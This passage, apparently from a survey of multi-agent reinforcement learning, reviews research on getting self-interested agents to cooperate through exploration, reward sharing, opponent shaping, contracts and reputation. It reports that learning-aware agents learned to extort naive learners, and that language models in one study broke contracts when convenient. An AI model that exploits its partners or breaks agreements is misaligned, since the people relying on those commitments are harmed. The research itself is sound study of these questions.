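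That might seem inevitable, since an agent without memory can't punish defection, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Waltman and Kaymak prove that such agents can nevertheless learn to cooperate. They analyse learners that almost never explore and that replace an action's estimated value with the latest reward it brought. Let the possible rewards be

$$u < v < w < z,$$

where $u$ is for cooperating with a defector, $v$ for mutual defection, $w$ for mutual cooperation and $z$ for defecting against a cooperator.

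If both agents are defecting, cooperation can start only when both try it in the same round, because an agent that tries it alone receives $u$ and goes back to defecting. But one agent trying defection is enough to end mutual cooperation, because the exploited partner starts defecting too and soon both agents are defecting.

Under $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, an agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Two defecting agents therefore both try cooperating with probability $\varepsilon^2/4$, while cooperation breaks down with probability about $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, cooperation is about 400 times as likely to break down as to start, so the agents almost always defect.

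Boltzmann exploration makes an action less likely the worse it looks. At a low temperature $T$, the probability of trying the worse action is roughly $e^{-\text{gap}/T}$, where the gap is the difference between the two estimated values. Two defectors therefore try cooperation together with a probability of about $e^{-2(v-u)/T}$, and cooperation breaks down with a probability of about $2e^{-(w-v)/T}$. As the temperature approaches zero, the agents converge to cooperation if

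$$w - v > 2(v - u)$$

and to defection if the inequality is reversed. The earlier payoff table lies exactly on the boundary, since $3 - 1 = 2(1 - 0)$, and the agents would cooperate about a third of the time. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 would lead them to cooperate almost always, although defecting would still be the better action in every single round.

Waltman and Kaymak then ran simulations with slower learning and with exploration that declined over time. They set $u = 0$ and $z = 10$ and ran each combination 50 times for 500,000 rounds. The table gives the number of runs in which both agents cooperated at the end, for four learning rates:

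| Exploration | $v$ | $w$ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 1 | 9 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Boltzmann | 2 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| Boltzmann | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 1 | 9 | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $v = 1$, $w = 9$ and a learning rate of 1, changing only the exploration rule changes the result from cooperation in every run to cooperation in none. Lowering the learning rate makes the $\varepsilon$-greedy agents cooperate more often but can make the Boltzmann agents cooperate less. An experiment with a single algorithm is therefore weak evidence about the general effects of separate rewards, even in a game with two actions.

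*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies a Q-learner that plays against itself and remembers the previous round. Smaller learning rates and less exploration made cooperation more likely, as the paper's theory predicts. A deep Q-network behaved similarly after it was first trained against a random opponent.

### Nine hundred agents with one network

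An agent that plays against itself uses one set of estimates for both players. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this sharing to 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and received its own average payoff as its reward. But the agents shared a policy, because a single deep Q-network was trained on all their experience and chose all their actions.

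Two agents each received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. When only one defected, it received $1 + D$ and its partner received $-D$. If a fraction $q$ of an agent's neighbours cooperate, defecting gives an average reward per neighbour of $q(1 + D)$ and cooperating gives $q - D(1 - q)$. Defecting always gives $D$ more, so the agents have a reason to cooperate only if their behaviour affects what their neighbours do later. The network could learn such effects because its input included the last actions of the agent and its neighbours.

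The agents used Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature that fell during training. Weng and Lee varied the early temperature, then stopped training and tested every version at the same low temperature. Cooperation fell steadily as early exploration or $D$ increased. With $D = 0.25$, it was relatively high at low exploration and declined sharply as exploration increased. These results are averages over 30 training runs.

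Learning remained stable, but the estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were nearly equal. At the test temperature of 0.1, an agent would choose the higher-valued action 73% of the time if the values differed by 0.1, and would choose at random if they were equal. Strong exploration thus seems to have left the agents close to indifferent rather than firmly preferring defection.

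Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the shared network, which has to learn from many agents whose behaviour keeps changing. In one test, they gave the network two extra inputs, the current temperature and how far training had progressed. With both inputs, cooperation stayed stable or rose slightly as exploration increased. Either input alone helped only at some levels of exploration. Because the payoffs had not changed, the results support the view that missing information contributed to the decline.

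In another test, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. The range of payoffs that supported cooperation no longer shrank steadily as exploration increased, and it partly recovered at high levels. Splitting the network may have made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but it also reduced overall cooperation so much that Weng and Lee lowered the threshold for counting cooperation as sustained to 15%, from 55% for the single network. The different thresholds make this result harder to interpret.

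Cooperation also depended on which agents played each other. Results were almost the same on the grid, a network of loosely connected clusters and a random network in which each agent had four neighbours. In a small-world network, where a few long-range links connect distant neighbourhoods, cooperation was low at every level of exploration. None of the agents learned from the population's total payoff, so the study doesn't show how much of the decline a shared reward would prevent.

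### Scarce apples and hunting wolves

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects with a single action, but in most environments it has to learn a sequence of actions to do either, and one may be harder to learn than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues investigated this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), using two games in which independent deep Q-networks each learned from their own rewards.

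In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which bring a reward of 1 and grow back after a while. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Removing the other agent brings no reward but leaves all the apples to the agent that fired. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away, and measured aggression by how often agents fired. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long.

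The reward for an apple was the same in every version of Gathering, so these differences come from the environment. When apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing the other. How much the agents' interests conflict therefore depends on the environment as well as the reward rule.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. A larger radius or a larger bonus for hunting together led to more joint captures. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Since the bonus is part of the reward, Wolfpack doesn't isolate the effect of the environment as cleanly as Gathering does.

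To check whether these games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues took policies that had become cooperative or aggressive in different versions, paired them in every combination and measured their returns. Let $R$ be the return from mutual cooperation, $P$ from mutual defection, $S$ from cooperating with a defector and $T$ from defecting against a cooperator. A game counts as a social dilemma if

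$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if at least one of $T > R$ (greed) and $P > S$ (fear) holds. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had both motives, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas. Some versions of Wolfpack were prisoner's dilemmas too, while others had only greed or only fear.

Games with the same kind of payoff table still responded differently to changes in the learners:

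| Change to the learners | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | Rises | Rises |
| Larger store of past experience | Falls | Falls |
| Larger neural network | Rises | Falls |

In Gathering, removing a rival with the beam increases an agent's reward only later, so an agent that gives more weight to future rewards has more reason to do it. Storing more experience helps agents learn to dodge the beam, and in Wolfpack it gives them more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

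Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by the difficulty of each behaviour. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring the other agent, but it has to aim to hit a moving rival. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier than hunting together, which requires coordination. In both games, the larger network made the harder behaviour more common. The explanation fits these results, but the study compared only two network sizes and did not measure difficulty separately. The results are still good evidence that greater capability does not consistently make learners more cooperative or less so.

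### Reputation in Clean Up

In Clean Up, five agents live beside an orchard and a river. Each agent earns rewards for the apples it eats, but apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in the river, and eventually they stop growing. Cleaning the river benefits everybody but takes time away from eating. Most agents rewarded only for their own apples don't learn to clean enough.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, kept the rewards separate but added a term for reputation. If $c_i$ measures how much agent $i$ has recently cleaned and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average, the agent also receives

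$$-\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_i, 0) - \beta \max(c_i - \bar{c}, 0).$$

On average, $\alpha$ was about 2.7 and $\beta$ about 0.18, so falling one unit behind the group is penalized 15 times as much as getting one unit ahead. The term is zero whenever everyone cleans equally, even if nobody cleans at all. It therefore doesn't reward agents for cleaning, but once some of them clean, it penalizes the rest for falling behind.

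Hughes and colleagues trained 120 agents with accurate information about who had cleaned and another 120 with very noisy information. They also had 120 people play in groups of five, with distinct colours and visible contributions in some rounds and anonymously in others. Both agents and people cleaned significantly more and earned more when individuals were identifiable.

The people earned money for their scores under the same rule in both conditions, so only their information changed, but the agents calculated their reputation term from the information they received, so noise also corrupted part of their reward. The agents' results therefore show that this combination of reward and information can reproduce the human pattern, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the information. The amounts of cleaning also can't be compared directly, because pollution and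 apple growth had different settings in the two experiments.

Both the agents and the people took turns cleaning more often when they were identifiable, and groups that took turns more often earned more. They could instead have divided the river into territories, but Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover by trial and error. When one agent leaves the river, the others soon find fewer apples unless somebody replaces it, so they get a clear signal about when to clean. Agents that begin by moving at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate territories long enough to learn that dividing the river would work.

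## Can self-interested agents be led to a result that is good for all?

Agents that each learn from their own reward can end up defecting even when all of them would earn more by cooperating. In experiments, designers have produced cooperation by changing the agents' rewards, how they learn, or the rules of the game. Changing the rewards is the simplest, but somebody needs the authority to do it. Agents that influence how others learn need no such authority, though they may use their influence to exploit the others. Contracts leave agents free to choose their actions, but only work if somebody enforces the payments.

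### Giving weight to the other agent's reward

Training both agents on the sum of their rewards removes the prisoner's dilemma, but a smaller change is enough. Let each agent learn from

$$R_i' = (1-w)\,R_i + w\,R_j,$$

where $w$ is the weight it gives to the other agent's reward. At $w = 0$ the agents are selfish, and at $w = 0.5$ they have identical rewards. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), each agent faces this comparison:

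| The other agent | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is at least as good from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $3$ | $5(1-w)$ | $w = 0.4$ |
| Defects | $5w$ | $1$ | $w = 0.2$ |

Above $w = 0.4$, cooperating is a dominant action, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does. Just above this threshold, the agents still have different objectives. At $w = 0.45$, for example, an outcome that gives agent 1 a reward of 5 and agent 2 a reward of 0 is worth 2.75 to agent 1 and 2.25 to agent 2.

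When $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the game becomes a version of Chicken. At $w = 0.3$, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3.5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Each agent therefore does better by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. Agents that put a little weight on each other's rewards can settle on an outcome where one earns 5 in the original game and the other earns nothing.

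Inequity aversion changes the rewards by penalising unequal results. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which an agent loses reward when it earns less than the group's average. This can work well if agents can punish one another, because those who fall behind then have a reason to punish whoever is taking advantage of them.

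Without a way to punish, the same penalty makes cooperation less attractive, since an agent that cooperates with a defector ends up 5 behind. A penalty for being ahead helps more. If an agent loses $b$ for every unit by which it leads, exploiting a cooperator yields $5 - 5b$, so cooperating is at least as good once $b$ reaches 0.4. But defecting remains the best reply to a defector, so there are two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the agents may still end up in the worse one.

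### The smallest transfer that removes a dilemma

Willis and colleagues ask how much of their own reward agents can keep if cooperation is to remain dominant. In their basic scheme, every agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, $s$ equals $1 - w$, so the agents in the game above can keep up to 60%.

The share falls as the group grows. Suppose that an agent gains $d$ by defecting and that its cooperation gives the other $n-1$ agents a total of $c$. After transfers, it keeps only $sd$ of the gain from defecting. If it cooperates, it receives a fraction $(1-s)/(n-1)$ of what the others gain. The two are equal when

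$$s = \frac{c}{c + d(n-1)}.$$

Cooperation is dominant if agents keep less than this share of their own rewards. With $c = 3$ and $d = 1$, the limit is 75% for two agents, 60% for three, 25% for ten and about 3% for a hundred. A full team reward corresponds to $s = 1/n$, so each of ten agents keeps 10% under a team reward but could keep just under 25% with cooperation still dominant.

Equal transfers are wasteful if agents affect only some of the others. If the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, each agent can pass a quarter of its reward back to the one that helped it and keep three quarters, however large the ring. If everyone affects everyone but distant agents matter much less, the share an agent can keep never falls below about 43%. Willis and colleagues find the best pattern of transfers with a linear program. Its solving time roughly tripled with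 each added agent and reached 86 seconds for 17 agents.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers estimated the share in video-game environments, where no formula is available. They first trained agents on their own rewards, so that selfish habits could form, and then gradually made them share more. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which stop growing back in any patch they strip bare. The group's average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, the level at which an agent gives its own reward 2.5 times as much weight as each other agent's. In Clean Up, also with seven agents, the best result came at 25%, where an agent gives its own reward twice as much weight as each other agent's.

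New agents trained at these levels did better than agents with a full team reward, where each agent's share would be about 14%. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when its own actions have a larger effect on its reward. In Clean Up, one agent came to spend all its time cleaning and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards. The comparison used only five training runs per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

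Sharing rewards doesn't solve every problem that looks like a dilemma. In a third game, agents could eat red mushrooms, which rewarded only the eater, or green ones, which rewarded everybody. Sharing did not help, because green mushrooms were already the better choice for a selfish agent in the long run. Agents trained from scratch failed to discover this. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected less than a single agent playing alone, which is a failure of coordination rather than a conflict of interest.

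The main objection to changing rewards is that somebody has to set the weights. A designer can set them for the agents it trains, but independent owners would have to agree on them, and some may have good reason to refuse. In Chicken, an agent that expects the other to give in can get 4 by standing firm, so it would do worse under an agreement that gives each agent 3. Willis and colleagues also assume that all agents value the reward equally and can make binding commitments.

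### Learning that anticipates learning

Agents that can't change each other's rewards may still be able to influence what the others learn. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, often called a naive learner, treats the other agent's policy as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for the other's next learning step. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" could become a partner.

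If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size $\eta$, its next update is

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

This update depends on agent 1's parameters, so agent 1 can influence it. A LOLA agent therefore tries to increase its return after the update, which for a small step is approximately

$$J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_2} J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

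Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to $\theta_1$, treating the last factor as a constant. The direction of agent 1's update becomes

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 + \eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_2} J_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2.$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can affect the direction of that change.

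A small example shows how this can lead to cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $r$ after agent 2 has cooperated and always defects after a defection. Agent 2 cooperates in every round with probability $q$. Their average rewards per round are

$$J_1 = 1 + 4q - rq - rq^2, \qquad J_2 = 1 - q + 4rq - rq^2.$$

If learning starts at $r = 0$ and $q = 0.5$, agent 1 always defects at first. Its ordinary gradient for $r$ is $-q - q^2 = -0.75$, because returning a favour lowers its immediate reward. But agent 1 would gain 4 per unit increase in $q$, and each unit increase in $r$ raises agent 2's gradient by $4 - 2q = 3$. With $\eta = 0.1$, LOLA therefore adds $0.1 \times 4 \times 3 = 1.2$ to agent 1's gradient. The total is $+0.45$, so agent 1 begins to return favours. Once $r$ passes one third, agent 2's gradient at $q = 0.5$ is positive, and agent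 2 learns to cooperate more.

Memory is essential here. In a single round, where agent 1 just cooperates with probability $p$, agent 2 gains $1 + p$ by defecting. A higher $p$ would strengthen agent 2's incentive to defect, so LOLA's extra term pushes agent 1 towards defection too.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated game that paid each agent −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Agents remembered the previous round. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, which is close to constant defection, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned policies resembling tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, LOLA agents averaged −1.17. The next table comes from a separate test and gives the average reward of the learner in each row:

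| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent gets a higher reward by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever method the other agent uses. In repeated Matching Pennies, LOLA's extra term also counteracted the rotation that keeps naive learners from settling, and LOLA agents nearly always learned to play both sides equally often.

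A LOLA agent needs the other agent's policy parameters and rewards, and has to know how the other learns. If it doesn't have the parameters, it can fit a model of the other's policy to the actions it observes, but this works less well. In the Coin Game, each of two agents has its own colour. An agent earns a point for picking up any coin and loses two points when the other picks up a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to fit a model. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

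LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. As a result, LOLA can move agents away from a stable point where they would otherwise stay. Stable opponent shaping, one of the proposed repairs, blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has strong convergence guarantees, according to *LOQA* (2024).

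### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) presents a simpler way to shape another agent. It changes the advantage, the measure of how much better an action was than expected, that an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm uses. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for any number of agents:

$$A_i^*(t) = A_i(t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \ne i} \Big( \sum_{k < t} \gamma^{t-k} A_i(k) \Big) A_j(t).$$

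Here $A_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s advantage at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if things have recently gone well for agent $i$, and actions that benefit the others then receive extra credit. If things have gone badly, those actions lose credit. For example, if $\beta\gamma = 0.1$ and an action has an advantage of 3 for the other agent, the action gains 0.6 in credit when the sum is 2 and loses 0.6 when the sum is −2. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learned behaviour closely resembles tit-for-tat.

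An agent using this rule needs estimates of the other agent's advantages, which depend on the other agent's rewards, but it doesn't need to differentiate through the other agent's learning step. The rule therefore takes less compute, which is one reason *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

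Tit-for-tat between two agents punishes only the defector, but with more than two agents this rule can also punish those that cooperated. The sum in brackets is the same for every $j$, so if one agent defects, agent $i$ becomes less inclined to help any of the others.

### When shaping becomes extortion

Other methods learn to shape another agent from how that agent changes over many games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes one such method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which treats the other agent's whole learning process as an environment. M-FOS can therefore plan for effects that LOLA would miss because it considers only one learning step ahead.

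*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives a policy gradient, COALA-PG, for this larger problem. The agent is a sequence model that sees a long history of games, including how the other agent's behaviour has changed, but never sees the other agent's policy or learning rule. Naive learners usually update after a batch of games played in parallel, so one action has only a slight effect on their next policy. That policy then affects every game in the next batch, and COALA-PG adds up these small effects. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, and in the same experiment its agents ended up defecting.

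The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, making cooperation the naive learners' best choice while keeping most of the benefit for themselves. When two extorting agents met and continued learning, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated fully. Agents that trained with a mixture of naive and learning-aware partners also learned to cooperate with one another. But agents in a group with only learning-aware members kept defecting against one another, because none of them could observe another agent learning from one game to the next.

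This also helps explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates the other agent taking naive learning steps from its current policy. After only a few steps, the simulated agent still behaves much like the real one, which resists extortion, so the LOLA agents learn to cooperate. After 20 steps, the simulated agent is easy to exploit, so both LOLA agents try to extort each other and earn little.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a neural network learn the update rule. After each 20-round match, their method, DUOS, adjusts an agent's policy using only the agent's own payoff table and what happened in the match. They trained the rule on long series of matches, 40% against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and the rest against agents that nearly always cooperated or defected.

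In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. Against a naive learner, DUOS eventually cooperated only 16.4% of the time, while the learner cooperated 92.9% of the time. These frequencies imply rewards of about 4.4 per round for DUOS and 0.6 for the naive learner, so shaping can leave a naive learner worse off than mutual defection, which would have earned it 1. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test but fixed DUOS to its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. DUOS had therefore obtained the learner's cooperation by continually changing its own policy.

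Agents that have learned to exploit can also harm one another. In Chicken, M-FOS, the related method SHAPER, and DUOS did not give way, so they mostly crashed. In the Coin Game, DUOS did not learn to shape and behaved like an ordinary policy-gradient learner. Lee and colleagues tried to include Advantage Alignment in their comparison but could not reproduce its published results.

The methods differ in what an agent has to know about the other while it is learning:

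| Method | Information about the other agent |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Its policy parameters (or a model fitted to its actions), rewards and learning rule |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of its advantages |
| M-FOS | Its policy in small matrix games; its rewards in the Coin Game |
| COALA-PG | Observed behaviour over many games |
| DUOS | Observed actions in each match |

Newer methods need less information about the partner, although they must first train with suitable partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, drop the fixed division between naive and learning-aware agents. They train sequence models with ordinary reinforcement learning against many kinds of partner. The models learn to adapt to a new partner within an episode and to cooperate without built-in assumptions about how the partner learns.

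Most of this evidence comes from games between two agents. Even the agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained with a varied group of partners met in pairs. In a larger group, one agent has less influence on what the others learn, and it is harder to tell who is responding to whom.

### Contracts

Agents could also agree to change their own rewards. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts, and the others accept or reject it. The contract specifies how much reward agents transfer to one another, depending on what happens in the game. It takes effect only if everyone accepts; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

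In the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract could require a defector to pay 2.5 to a cooperator:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. Both agents have a reason to sign, because without the agreement they would both defect and earn 1 each. Any payment above 2 would work, and if both cooperate, neither has to pay.

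Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in Markov games where every agent sees the full state, if the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. The agent that proposes the contract only has to offer the others as much as they would get by refusing, and it keeps the rest, so it earns most by proposing a contract that maximises the total.

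By the same argument, the result can be very unfair. The proposer in the prisoner's dilemma could add a signing fee of 2. The other agent would then earn $3 - 2 = 1$, no more than it would by refusing, while the proposer would earn 5. The agents would cooperate, but their rewards would be almost as unequal as if one had exploited the other.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Some agents had to learn what each contract was worth while learning to play, so they settled on poor contracts in the more complex games. A method called MOCA avoids this by first training agents under randomly chosen contracts. It then fixes their behaviour in the game and trains them only to propose and accept contracts.

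With contracts, agents reached the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In the complex games, MOCA nearly always did at least as well as a central controller trained on the group's total reward, and often much better, since a controller has to search through every combination of actions. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game, where selfish learners did best because the agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

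One game shows why payments are more flexible than promises to act. An ambulance approaches a merge behind several cars and loses 100 per step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would not agree to wait for nothing, but they accept if the ambulance pays them. Voluntary gifts between agents did not produce the same results, because an agent that has already received help has no reason to pay for it.

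The researchers chose a simple form for these contracts in each game, such as a payment per piece of waste removed from the river, and the agents chose only the amount. Cooperation can also break down if more than one agent can propose contracts, because an agent can use its own contract to strengthen its position before another agent makes an offer.

Enforcement is a larger problem. In the experiments, the environment transfers the payments automatically, so no agent can break a contract. A designer can arrange this within a single system, and auctions among sub-agents rely on it. Independent agents need courts or smart contracts, which are programs that make the payments automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an outside authority must know what the agents agreed to before it can intervene correctly, and compares contracts written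 in ordinary language with more formal ones.

Recent tests with language models suggest that agreement alone is not enough. In *CoopEval* (2026), models vote on proposed payments, which become part of the game only if everyone signs. But in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models were free to break their contracts and often did so when it was convenient. Instructing the models not to break contracts, or giving them a reason to care about future dealings, reduced violations but often lowered their earnings substantially.

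### Reputation learned from neighbours

Reputation may discourage defection without a written agreement. In many earlier studies, the designer decided which behaviour deserved a good reputation. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents learn this for themselves.

They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played social dilemmas with its four neighbours. Every agent had two neural networks, one to choose between cooperating and defecting and one to rate its neighbours. An agent's reputation $P$ was a running average of the ratings it received, between 0 and 1. If it earned $r$ in the game, it learned from

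$$\beta r + (1 - \beta) P r.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$. A defector that earns 1.3 in the game and has a reputation of 0.1 gets a training reward of about 0.72, while a cooperator that earns 1 and has a reputation of 0.75 gets about 0.88. Defecting earns more in the game but gives a smaller training reward.

The rating network learned from how its ratings changed the neighbours' behaviour and, in turn, the agent's own results. It also received a penalty when its ratings differed from other agents' ratings. A small penalty led to the most cooperation. The agents gave defectors ratings close to zero but were slower to give cooperators good ones.

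Ren and colleagues compared this method with agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions, and with agents that saw reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. The table shows how often agents cooperated after training:

| Payoffs for exploiting and being exploited | Past actions only | Reputation visible | Reputation also affects reward |
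|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 1.3 and −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Information about reputation was almost enough for agents to cooperate in the mild dilemma, but in the harsher one it had no effect unless it also changed the rewards. Cooperation declined at first, while agents were still learning whom to trust, but survived in small clusters that later grew. When the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rose to 1.37, agents found it harder to identify cooperators and cooperation declined.

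The study shows that a learned norm can work in a large population, although each agent dealt with only four others. Somebody still has to set the rewards, as the designer did here by choosing how much reputation counted. An agent whose owner set $\beta = 1$ would learn only from its payoffs in the game and could ignore a bad reputation unless its neighbours stopped cooperating with it.

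## Can sub-agents with separate objectives still make up one good agent?

When the agents are parts of one machine, the designer can set every part's reward freely. The designer could give all the parts the same return, as in a coagent network, but then each part's training signal is noisy. A separate reward is often easier to learn from because it depends on fewer things. However, every part can do well on its own reward while the whole machine does badly, depending on how the parts' rewards are connected to the overall goal.

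### Adding up values

In the simplest arrangement, the sub-agents' rewards add up to the overall reward. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) splits the overall reward into parts, $R = \sum_j R_j$, and assigns each part to one sub-agent. Sub-agent $j$ learns $Q_j(s,a)$, the expected return from its part of the reward after action $a$ in state $s$. Each sub-agent sends its values to an arbitrator, which adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

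Suppose that two sub-agents face three options:

| Option | Value to sub-agent 1 | Value to sub-agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The arbitrator picks M. If the sub-agents had recommended only their highest-valued actions, the arbitrator would have received only L and R and missed M, the best option. This is one advantage of having sub-agents report values instead.

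Summing the values can still lead to a bad choice one step earlier. Suppose the whole agent must first choose between going to this junction and taking a sure 15 elsewhere. A sub-agent that uses Q-learning values the junction as if the action taken there will be the best one for that sub-agent. Each therefore values the junction at 10, and the arbitrator adds these up to 20. It chooses the junction over the 15, then picks M and gets 12. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the Q-learning rule always assumes that the sub-agent's own best action comes next.

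In general, the sum of the sub-agents' separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of their sum:

$$\sum_j \max_{a} Q_j(s,a) \ \ge\ \max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s,a).$$

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every sub-agent, so the error measures how much the sub-agents disagree.

Russell and Zimdars fix this by using Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows. After each step, each sub-agent updates its estimate towards $r_j + \gamma Q_j(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the arbitrator's next action. At the junction that action is M, so each sub-agent learns a value of 6. The junction's total value is now 12, so the agent takes the 15.

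Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove why this works. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest sum in the next state, adding up the sub-agents' targets gives

$$\sum_j \big[r_j + \gamma Q_j(s', a^*)\big] = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ and $Q$ are the totals. The right-hand side is the Q-learning target for a single agent with the overall reward. The sub-agents have separate rewards, but together they carry out the same update as one learner.

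### Agents that never make up their minds

Overestimated values can also keep an agent from ever reaching a goal. Laroche and colleagues describe a state with three actions: reach sub-agent 1's goal, reach sub-agent 2's goal, or stay put. Reaching either goal ends the episode. If each goal is worth 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, going to one of them has a total value of 10. Staying put appears to be worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 18$, because each sub-agent computes its value as if the agent will go to that sub-agent's goal on the next step. The agent therefore stays put forever and earns nothing. When the two goals are worth the same, this happens whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

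They found such traps, which they call attractors, in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, gaining 1 for each fruit collected and losing 10 for touching either of two ghosts. Each possible fruit position and each ghost has its own sub-agent. If three fruits lie two steps away in different directions and a wall blocks the fourth, bumping into the wall has a total value of $3\gamma^2$. Moving towards any fruit is worth $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$, since it brings the player closer to that fruit but further from the other two. At $\gamma = 0.9$ these values are 2.43 and 2.36, so the player keeps bumping into the wall.

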